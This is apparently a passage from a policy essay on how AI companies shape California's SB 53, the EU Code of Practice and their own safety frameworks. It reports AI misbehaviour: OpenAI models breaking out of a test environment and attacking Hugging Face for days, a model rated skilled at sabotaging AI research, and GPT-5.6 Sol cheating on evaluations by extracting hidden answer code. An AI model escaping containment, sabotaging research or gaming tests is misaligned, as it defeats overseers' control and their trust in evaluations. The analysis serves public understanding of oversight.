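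The September amendments also reduced what the public can see. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that they used only internally. Now developers send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. Committee staff had called the publication requirement "particularly important" because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, makes that concern look well founded.

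The definition of a critical safety incident also became narrower. In the July draft, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counted as an incident in itself. Under the final law, it counts only if someone is killed or injured as a result. A foreign government could steal a developer's most capable model, and if no one was killed or injured, the developer would have no duty under this law to tell California.

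### What the industry asked for and what it got

The fullest list of requests came from a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce. It included TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, to which Google and Meta belong. The coalition opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the coalition's July letter at length. The September amendments matched some of the letter's requests but not others.

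| Request in July | Result in September |
|---|---|
| Base the law's coverage on a model's risk, not the developer's size | Not met; the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million |
| Limit the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered | Met; the power disappeared |
| Leave public information, blackmail and cyber threats out of the definition of catastrophic risk | Met for public information only |
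| Require less detail, and let existing model cards replace transparency reports | Largely met |
| Penalise false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Partly met; reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| Keep contractors out of the definition of "employee" for whistleblowers | Met |
| Allow redaction of any confidential business information | Not met |
| Allow more time to investigate incidents, and 60 days to correct a violation | Not met |
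| Relieve developers of responsibility for models that others have modified | Not met, according to the coalition |

Wiener's amendments removed the protection for contractors altogether, which was more than the coalition had asked for. The coalition had worried that calling contractors "employees" would confuse other parts of employment law, so it suggested a new term, "covered person", that would have protected both employees and contractors. Leaving contractors out is hard to justify by the risk of confusion, because outside specialists who test a model for dangerous abilities may be among the first to notice a problem.

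In September, the coalition thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill. It complained that a developer might have to pay $1 million for a paperwork error. The September text was stricter on such penalties than the July one, which had capped fines for harmless and unknowing violations at $10,000 and given developers 30 days to correct the first one.

Unlike the trade associations, Anthropic supported the bill. In its letter, which the California Legislature printed with the September analysis, Anthropic contrasted the bill's disclosure duties with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It said the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and would keep competitive pressure from leading them to disclose less. If both claims are true, the law would cost Anthropic almost nothing to obey and would prevent its rivals from disclosing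 less, so the company had commercial as well as public-spirited reasons to support it.

When committee staff proposed a $100 million revenue threshold for the bill in July, they noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in its own proposal for transparency rules. The threshold that later replaced it exempted more companies from the heavier duties than Anthropic's would have.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Code of Practice or made a safety-testing agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains no such general exemption, but it lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, a small part of what OpenAI wanted. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, argued that the September amendments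 had further weakened OpenAI's complaints about stifling innovation.

Google and Meta were less visible. According to a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Vice Chair Diane Dixon asked Wiener at a committee hearing on 11 September why the large platforms had taken no position, and he replied that he could not speak for them. Companies have a reason to leave such work to trade associations, which can oppose a popular safety bill without any one company's name being attached.

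### Did these requests change the bill?

A request that matches the final text is weak evidence on its own that the request caused the change, because the legislature might have made the same change anyway. Wiener told the September hearing that he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration", and Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, also described negotiations with stakeholders and the administration. The governor had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and could veto this one, so Wiener might have given up audits because the governor's staff disliked them, whatever the companies thought. The staff might also have been repeating what companies had told them. Without a record of those conversations, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

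The coalition also asked for many changes. If a legislature intends to soften a bill, anyone who sends it a long list of ways to do so will get some of them. The failed requests therefore matter as much as the successful ones, and they included several that companies would have valued, such as the 60 days to correct violations.

However, comparing developers' requests with amendments can miss earlier influence. SB 53 never contained a ban on releasing dangerous models, so nobody had to lobby against one in 2025. If Wiener left out binding requirements because SB 1047 had been defeated, the companies that helped defeat that bill benefited again without making a written request.

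Three of the September changes deserve closer attention because committee staff had defended the earlier text or because the amendment went beyond its stated purpose. The first is the removal of the audit requirement. Staff had argued at length that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves, and the governor's own experts had recommended third-party assessment. The floor analysis lists the deletion without explaining it. One possible reason is that companies and others had warned of too few qualified auditors, but the July text had dealt with this by delaying audits until 2030, and Illinois later chose 2028. The deletion is therefore the best candidate for a harmful change. The coalition's July letter could not have asked for it, because the letter concerned a version of the bill without audits. The industry probably objected once the committee had added them, but that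 is an inference and not a documented request.

There is better evidence that the industry asked legislators to remove the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers. The coalition objected to giving that power to an official without technical expertise, while staff had praised the flexibility it offered. Here, though, the legislature had a respectable reason to agree with the industry, because elected legislators normally decide whom a law binds. The change will still help companies, because if new training methods make the threshold of 10^26 operations obsolete, California will have to pass another bill to update it, and the industry will be able to lobby over that bill too.

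Of the three changes, the removal of contractors is the closest to capture, because a request for it is documented and the result seems worse for the public. But the letter also proposed a milder alternative, which leaves some doubt about who wanted contractors removed completely. Together, the three changes make it likely that the industry weakened SB 53. They do not show that the public would have been better off without the law, so if this was capture, it was the weak kind that Carpenter and Moss describe.

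### The European Code of Practice

The experts who drafted the Code published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025. Birhane and colleagues, in their study of capture, repeat a claim from earlier work that the drafters weakened the Code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The drafts support part of this claim.

The first draft listed six types of systemic risk that developers would have to address: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, the use of models to automate AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, four remained compulsory. Discrimination had moved to a list of additional risks that developers might consider, alongside other threats to fundamental rights. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act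 protested that this made assessing such risks voluntary.

The final Code kept the same four compulsory risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also requires developers to follow a process for identifying other risks, in which they must consider risks to fundamental rights. "Optional" therefore describes the status of those risks fairly well in the third draft but less well in the final text. Developers still have wide discretion to conclude that their models pose no systemic risk of that kind.

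The Code's general rule on outside assessment became firmer between the first draft and the final version, which contradicts the claim that every stage weakened the Code. The first draft mentioned independent expert assessment only in general terms. The final Code makes evaluation by qualified outsiders the normal rule for models with systemic risk. A developer may go without it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searches properly and cannot find a qualified evaluator. Those exceptions could become large in practice, but the general rule still requires more than SB 53, which lets developers decide whether to use outside evaluators.

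The evidence that industry pressure caused the change on discrimination is circumstantial. Developers had their own workshops with the drafters, which most of the roughly one thousand other participants did not, and Google and Meta both criticised the Code publicly in early 2025. But the drafters also had a legal reason for a shorter list. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas even a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate. Other European laws also already cover such discrimination. The parliamentarians had a good reply, since the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions effects on fundamental rights. The text of the drafts does not show whether the drafters adopted the narrower reading because they found it more convincing or because companies wanted it.

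### What experts and journalists report

The drafting history of a single law does not show whether companies use the same methods elsewhere. To explore this question, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most were with researchers and people at think tanks or advocacy groups. One was with a current congressional staffer, one was with a former staffer, and four were with people from European or British organisations. The researchers did not contact anyone who worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models.

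Interviewees described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, or direct participation in policymaking, came up in 13, influence over academics in ten, and management of the information that reaches officials in nine. Most interviewees feared weak regulation, or none, more than the excessive regulation that features in popular accounts of capture. Their European examples included attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its computing thresholds.

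Most of the experts interviewed did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They said this before any of the state laws on frontier AI existed, when there was little American regulation to capture. The interviewer also showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms and asked which were most relevant, which may have prompted answers they would not otherwise have given. That 15 of the 17 interviews raised agenda-setting is good evidence that informed people regard it as important, but it does not measure how often companies succeed at it.

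The prominence of agenda-setting fits the history of SB 53, which never contained SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. Researchers find this form of influence difficult to document because a proposal that nobody makes leaves no record, unlike an amendment, which they can find by comparing two versions of a text.

Birhane and colleagues used news reports instead of interviews. They tested their list of mechanisms on 25 articles and then applied it to another 75 from Reuters. They say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, so their count of 249 instances is not an estimate of it. Their study is more informative about the arguments that accompany attempts at capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest.

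News coverage is also an imperfect record of lobbying. The same researchers cite earlier work on the *New York Times*, which found that representatives of commercial technology companies supplied 67% of the quotations and civil society supplied 6%. Journalists who rely so heavily on companies may report the companies' arguments accurately and still miss much of what the companies ask for in private.

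### Lobbying and election spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, the government watchdog group POGO's investigation of federal disclosures. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in the first nine months of 2026.

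These sums are small for companies of this size, and they do not show what the companies wanted. Nvidia, for example, makes the chips that others use to train their models, and it has large interests in export controls that have little to do with safety frameworks. Federal disclosures list the subjects a company lobbied on but not how much it spent on each bill. They also exclude lobbying of state legislatures, which have passed the only American frontier-AI laws so far, so a company could have rewritten SB 53 without spending anything on federal lobbying.

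Election spending can be much larger. Birhane and colleagues describe a new super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies that favour the industry. In August 2025, while legislators were still debating SB 53, Meta created its own committee for California's elections. Anthropic, by contrast, announced a $20 million gift in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

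The money is therefore less one-sided than some critics claim. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO notes in the same article that companies differ and that some favour more oversight. But spending by companies with opposing views does not guarantee a balanced result. Anthropic and its rivals disagree about whether there should be binding safety laws, yet each would gain from lower fines or a narrower duty to report incidents. A legislator who hears from both sides may hear very little support for high fines or broad reporting duties.

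A threat of election spending may also work without any money being spent. If a legislator drops an amendment because she fears a well-funded opponent, the filings won't show it. The reported totals therefore probably understate the pressure on legislators, and they are weak evidence of whether it worked.

### Why legislators need the industry's expertise

Some of what the trade associations told California was correct and useful. They pointed out that a developer who releases a model openly cannot monitor what others later do with it, so it could not meet a duty to report every incident involving the model. They warned that a detailed public description of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. They also argued that computing power is a poor measure of danger. The governor's experts agreed and suggested using computing power only as a first filter.

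The associations were not always reliable. In July, the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, attacked SB 53 for using a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which the version before the committee did not contain. Legislators can check a mistake about their own bill, but they have far more difficulty checking a claim about how a model behaves or what a test would cost, and the industry's knowledge gives it the most power on those questions.

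The coalition also admitted that its members did not all want the same thing. In its letter, it warned legislators to take "competing viewpoints in industry" seriously so that the law would not give some companies an advantage over others. This is useful advice because comparing those viewpoints lets legislators use the industry's expertise with less risk. If one developer says that a test is impractical, legislators can ask a rival that already runs it. This works less well when every developer would prefer to avoid the test.

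Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, used comments sent to federal agencies to test the common fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. They collected responses to 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, removed the shortest comments and mass mailings, and analysed the remaining 2,664. They used software to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared groups of commenters while allowing for the length of their comments.

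Businesses included fewer citations in their comments than most other groups did. Comments from universities, civil-society organisations, governments and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies capture agencies by flooding them with information. They also see a conflict between the industry's calls for evidence-based policy and the little evidence it cites.

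That second conclusion is too harsh. The study counts citations, so a developer that describes an unpublished test of its own model gets no credit for it, although an official might find this more useful than ten academic references. "Business" also includes firms that don't train frontier models. And the study did not examine whether any comment changed a rule. Tran and colleagues describe some earlier studies in which businesses had disproportionate influence over final rules, and others that found only weak links between what commenters asked for and what agencies did. One analysis of 854 federal rules found that when an agency cited a comment, about two-thirds of the time it made no accompanying change to the binding text.

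The study does raise a concern about the research companies cite. About half of business comments referred to the company's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. But 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this as a pattern to study further. Preprints are normal in a field that moves this fast, and many are sound. But an official who receives one from a company has only the company's word that the experiment was done properly, and can't know about experiments the company decided not to write up.

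## What happens when a developer writes the safety framework it must follow?

Lobbying over SB 53's text ended when Governor Newsom signed the bill, but the law left companies to write much of its standard themselves. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own safety framework. The company therefore sets the standard, decides what it means in hard cases, and can amend it if it proves inconvenient. A rival or a member of the public who thinks a company has misread its framework can complain to the attorney general, but only he can sue for the penalty.

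### The price of a precise promise

Before 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. Elon Musk's xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and soon afterwards released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The Information reported, citing company documents, that the release violated the policy. AI Lab Watch, which tracks leading developers' safety practices, had noticed the violation, and its head, Zach Stein-Perlman, accused xAI of "trying to do so quietly". Newsom signed SB 53 the same week, but the law did not take effect until January, so xAI faced no penalty under it.

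A large developer could be fined up to $1 million for a similar breach today. That should make frameworks more reliable, but it also changes what companies will want to put in them, because they can be fined for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one. A lawyer reviewing a draft will probably check whether the company could later prove it had done what each sentence says.

The fine may still be too small to make a company keep an expensive promise. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, and holding back a new model for two weeks would cost it 5% of its revenue over that period, or about $19 million. The fine for a single violation is at most $1 million, so once the model is ready, breaking the promise is cheaper than keeping it. Never making the promise would have been cheaper still, because the developer would also avoid the fine.

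Besides leading to fines, a broken promise can be used as evidence in a case brought under another law. The California Attorney General's November 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This threat gives companies more reason to follow their policies, but also to write policies that can't be quoted against them.

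Companies also have reasons to make firm commitments. Business customers and safety researchers may prefer companies that do, and New York's requirement to describe these matters "in detail" will apply from 2027. Vague language can also be honest, because tests go out of date quickly. A framework's wording is therefore weak evidence of a company's motives, and how the company acts when following the framework would hurt its business is better evidence. OpenAI provided an example within weeks of SB 53 taking effect.

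### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two main capability thresholds, "High" and the more dangerous "Critical". A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities.

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so at a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests. In one, which simulates attacks on a computer network, it completed 80% of the scenarios, and its predecessor completed 53%. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

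OpenAI then took substantial steps against misuse by outsiders. It monitored conversations for dangerous requests, required some heavy users to verify their identity, and had testers spend about 3,500 hours trying to defeat the monitoring system. The dispute was about misalignment safeguards rather than these measures. Misalignment safeguards protect against the model itself deceiving the company, sabotaging its research or hiding what the model can do.

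OpenAI had been monitoring its own staff's use of Codex models for five months. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not stop a harmful action as it happened. The company acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. If the framework required such safeguards for this model, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it complied. The company wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous on this point.

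| Reading of the framework | When misalignment safeguards are required |
|---|---|
| The impression OpenAI conceded its wording could give | For "any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity" |
| The meaning OpenAI said it had intended | When High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to work independently over an extended period. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had enough of this ability to matter, so under the second reading the company did not have to add further safeguards.

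The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged within days that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the exchange that followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53, and that tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

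OpenAI's reading has a sensible rationale. A model that is very good at hacking but loses track of its task after ten minutes is unlikely to sabotage a research programme or copy itself to another computer and keep running there. OpenAI had also chosen the High rating when its evidence would have let it argue for a lower one. If a cautious rating brings heavier duties and then an accusation of lawbreaking, the next company may rate its model lower.

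OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was much weaker. The company admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Elsewhere in the system card, it took the model's success in the network simulation as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested the model before release, found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work.

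Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, rated the model as better than human practitioners at sabotaging AI research, though it used short tasks and seldom saw the model deceive anyone. It warned that such results might weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI relied largely on that kind of argument to justify leaving out the safeguards.

OpenAI also applied two different standards of proof. For hacking ability, being unable to rule out danger was enough for the company to act. For autonomy, it treated the lack of good evidence as a reason not to act, although it had not yet built the tests that might have provided that evidence. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both, it would have put the safeguards in place. It may have had good practical reasons for the difference, but the more lenient standard also let it release the model on schedule.

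The critics seem to have the better argument about the wording, since OpenAI conceded that the text could be read their way. It is harder to say whether a court would find a violation. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework, so a sincere misreading would not necessarily be a defence. The statute also directs courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes, but it does not specify whose interpretation of a framework prevails, and a judge might give weight to that of the company that wrote it.

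No authority has publicly answered the question. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state later sued OpenAI after a different incident and under more general laws, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has yet ruled on the suit.

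### An argument over the "Critical" threshold

A High rating may require OpenAI to add safeguards, but a Critical rating would require it to stop work. In July 2026, after two of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, several safety advocates argued that the company had reached the Critical threshold. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model.

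Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, described two ways a model can count as Critical in cybersecurity. It can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no human guidance. OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" if a model reached that level.

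Calvin thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed that a plain reading supported this, because the models had worked through a weekend without guidance and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he also saw how OpenAI might disagree. The first route requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the models might not have shown they could find the most severe kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

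The second route fits the attack better, but it also leaves room for argument. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target and whether combining known techniques in an unusual order counts as a new strategy. But OpenAI makes the first decision on both questions, and answering "yes" would interrupt its most valuable work.

The promised halt is also less strict than it sounds. It lasts until "we have specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this lets OpenAI resume once it has written the standards, and OpenAI would judge those standards itself. Calvin understood the pledge as requiring safeguards to be in place before development continued, and OpenAI may well have intended this. But critics who hold it to that broader duty would be relying on the company's intent, and in February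 OpenAI narrowed a duty by relying on its own account of what it had intended.

OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. A company needs time to investigate an event like this, but SB 53 sets no deadline for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Until the company decides that a model has crossed one, it has not accepted any duty to halt.

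The attack is also relevant to the argument from February. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity, and the attacking models reportedly ran on their own for days, which looks like the long-range autonomy that GPT-5.3-Codex supposedly lacked. On OpenAI's own reading, the misalignment safeguards should have been compulsory by then, and Johnston asked where they were. The attack does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about the earlier, weaker model, but it suggests that OpenAI could not rely on a model's lack of autonomy for long, since only five months had passed.

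SB 53 had made the Preparedness Framework binding six months before Nolan's July article called it a voluntary commitment. If the unreleased model was Critical under the framework and OpenAI continued anyway, the company may have broken the law.

### When the company changes the promise

A company can also replace a promise it finds too burdensome. Companies usually justify this by saying that rivals have not made the same promise, and two of the leading developers have written this reasoning into their frameworks.

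In April 2025, OpenAI revised the safety framework it had written for itself. The new version allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do this, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has released such a system, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that withholding a dangerous capability protects few people once it is freely available from someone else.

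That is sometimes true, because if anyone can download a model that writes working malware, a second company does little to protect the public by refusing to sell a similar one. But the clause also ties OpenAI's standard to the conduct of its least careful competitor. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI's at 8, and a newcomer released a model with safeguards rated 2, the requirement to remain more protective would allow OpenAI to drop to 3. The condition about overall risk might prevent so large a fall, but OpenAI also judges whether that condition is met, and it would do so while losing customers to the newcomer.

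Anthropic went further with a new version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped an unconditional pledge, in place since 2023, to pause the development of more capable models if the company could not make them adequately safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the pledge, the company introduced regular risk reports and published plans for its safety work.

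Anthropic argued that a careful company that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because less careful companies would carry on and set the pace, while the one that stopped would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. This is a real collective-action problem, in which each company might prefer that all of them paused but none wants to pause alone. Admitting this is also more honest than leaving a pledge in place with no intention of honouring it.

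Critics could reply that a pledge to pause matters only in a close race, because a company with a comfortable lead loses little by stopping for a while. A promise that applies mainly to a company with such a lead therefore rules out very little. Anthropic also removed the old pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 had made it enforceable, which invites suspicion. The timing does not prove a motive, since competition and faster technical progress would explain the change equally well. Whatever the motive, the law did not hold Anthropic to the strongest promise it had made.

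Both companies' reasoning supports a rule that binds all developers equally, since nobody would then have to pause alone. SB 53 contains no such rule. The law may well have kept competition from reducing what developers disclose, as Anthropic hoped when it supported the bill, but it did not prevent competition from reducing what they promised to do.

### What the duty to publish changes achieves

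SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

The 30-day rule makes it hard to weaken a framework in secret. Journalists and advocacy groups can compare the old text with the new and ask the company to defend the difference. The law's ban on false statements also covers the company's stated reason for the change. A company that cited new scientific evidence for a change it had made to meet a launch date would take a legal risk, especially if its safety staff knew the real reason and reported it.

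But the law sets no standard for the justification. "Our competitors do less" appears to be enough, provided it is true. The law also does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the company is the first to judge whether it has to publish anything.

The three cases show that whether the public learns of a change can depend on the form it takes. Anthropic replaced its policy openly, so the public could see what it had removed. If OpenAI uses its clause about rivals, it could argue that it has not modified its framework, because the framework already allows the adjustment. Its only duty to announce the adjustment would then come from its own conditions, although breaking those would also be a violation.

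OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex is the hardest to classify. If the original wording required misalignment safeguards for every High model, the note removed a safety duty, which is surely a material change, and OpenAI would have had to publish a modified framework with a justification by about 7 March 2026. If the note only explained what the framework had always meant, nothing had changed and no deadline applied. OpenAI took the second view and promised to make the framework's meaning more explicit in "future versions". It disclosed this reading publicly, but a company that presents a change as a clarification can relax a duty without having to publish and justify an amendment.

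### How a company's reading becomes the accepted one

A company's generous reading of its own framework can become capture if officials and courts adopt it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career studying how this happened in American employment law.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little detail on how to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, a 1992 study of 346 organisations, Edelman argued that employers responded to this ambiguity by creating visible signs of compliance, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures. Employers could then show attention to the law while leaving managers largely free to run the business as before. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these structures between employers, often by advising that such measures would protect against lawsuits.

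At first this was only advice, but as more employers adopted the structures, judges began to see them as what a responsible employer does. Edelman and several colleagues examined 1,024 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated the existence of such structures as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court held that employers could defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had reasonable procedures that the employee had unreasonably failed to use. Employers had thus helped define the law that governed them, a process Edelman called legal endogeneity.

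Nobody in this account needs to lobby or deceive anyone. A judge with no expertise in personnel management sees that every large employer has a complaints procedure and reasonably concludes that having one is good practice. A compliance officer hired for appearances may also take the job seriously. Edelman accepted that some of these structures changed how employers behaved, but she argued that courts often didn't check whether a given structure had done so.

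California's SB 53 is vague about what a good safety framework contains, and few judges could assess one without help. The law also requires each developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". If several companies decide that misalignment safeguards are necessary only for highly autonomous models, their interpretation could become the consensus the law refers to, and a regulator who later objected would have to explain why the whole industry was wrong.

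OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex also resembles Edelman's cases. Its spokesperson cited the company's "full testing and governance process" and the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group. The group may have argued hard about the model's autonomy, or it may have approved what management had already decided. The group's existence cannot show which, just as having a complaints office could not show whether an employer treated its workers fairly.

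The comparison has limits. Edelman described a change that took decades and involved thousands of employers, whereas SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and binds only a few companies. Watchdogs read those companies' frameworks closely, and one challenged OpenAI's interpretation within a week. No court has accepted that interpretation, and the attorney general's silence is not agreement. But while that silence lasts, other developers have to decide what their own frameworks require for models that are good at hacking, and they have only one example to consult, in which a company chose the less demanding interpretation and released its model.

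## Can required evaluations and audits be trusted when the developer controls them?

Many duties in a safety framework begin only when an evaluation shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold, so a developer that controls the evaluation also has some control over its own duties. OpenAI, for example, could say it had no evidence of long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex partly because it had not built a good test for it. A developer can influence the outcome without falsifying anything, by choosing which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, which version to test, how to score the answers, when to give outsiders access and what they may publish. Most of these decisions have an innocent explanation, which makes a biased result hard to prove.

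### One good result out of five

A developer that controls an evaluation can choose among results that differ only by chance, because the same model can score differently each time it is run on the same test. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper by researchers at RAND and Interface, cites an experiment in which a model's results varied across ten runs of one science test. It also cites studies in which rewording the questions changed the results substantially.

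Suppose a model really is over a danger threshold but has a 20% chance of scoring below it in any one run. A developer that tests it once will get a falsely reassuring result one time in five. If the developer runs the test five times, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one reassuring result is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

After ten runs it is 89%. A developer that publishes only its lowest score can therefore usually report a safe-looking result without falsifying any numbers.

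A reassuring score is weaker evidence of safety if the developer picked it from several runs. Suppose a reader thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or over the threshold, and knows that a safe model scores below the threshold in 95% of runs. If the developer ran the test once and reported a score below the threshold, the reader should be about 83% confident that the model is safe. If the developer picked that score as the best of five runs, the reader should be only about 60% confident.

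The developer can remove most of this problem by choosing a decision rule before testing starts. If it commits to five runs and follows the majority, a dangerous model passes only about 6% of the time. If it instead fails the model on a single score over the threshold, it will almost never miss a dangerous model, but it will flag a safe one about 23% of the time. Companies could reasonably choose different rules, as long as they choose before seeing the scores and say how many runs they made.

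More runs do not help if the test itself is poor, since the same flaw affects all of them.

### Choices that move a score

Meta's testing of Llama 3, a model that anyone could download, shows why the choice of test matters. According to Paskov and colleagues, Meta checked whether the model complied with requests for harmful content, but did not account for malicious users removing the safeguards that made it refuse, which they could do cheaply with some further training.

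Elicitation gives developers even more room to influence results. Better tools, better prompts or extra training can raise a model's score considerably, and Paskov and colleagues found no protocol governing how developers use or document these methods. A company that wants a low danger score can stop improving the test set-up early. It might have good reasons to stop, such as a launch date or the cost of computing, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell how much ability the testers left undiscovered.

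How a test is scored can matter even more. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

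| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR published all three estimates and said none was robust. A developer reporting on its own model could have published only the estimate that suited it and justified the choice in a footnote.

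METR still concluded that Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the model did not reach even the lower High threshold, which METR's published conclusion did not address. Someone who knew only that an outside evaluator had examined the model might easily assume that METR had confirmed OpenAI's rating. METR had confirmed only that the model was below Critical, partly using OpenAI's own numbers.

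An evaluation's usefulness also depends on which version of the model is tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes. By then each company had released a newer model that it said improved on the ones its rival had tested, but the tests could not confirm this. OpenAI gave METR much better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, providing the final version, another that it called "railfree", and the model's unedited reasoning. However, the model's behaviour during testing raised a problem that access to the right version does not solve.

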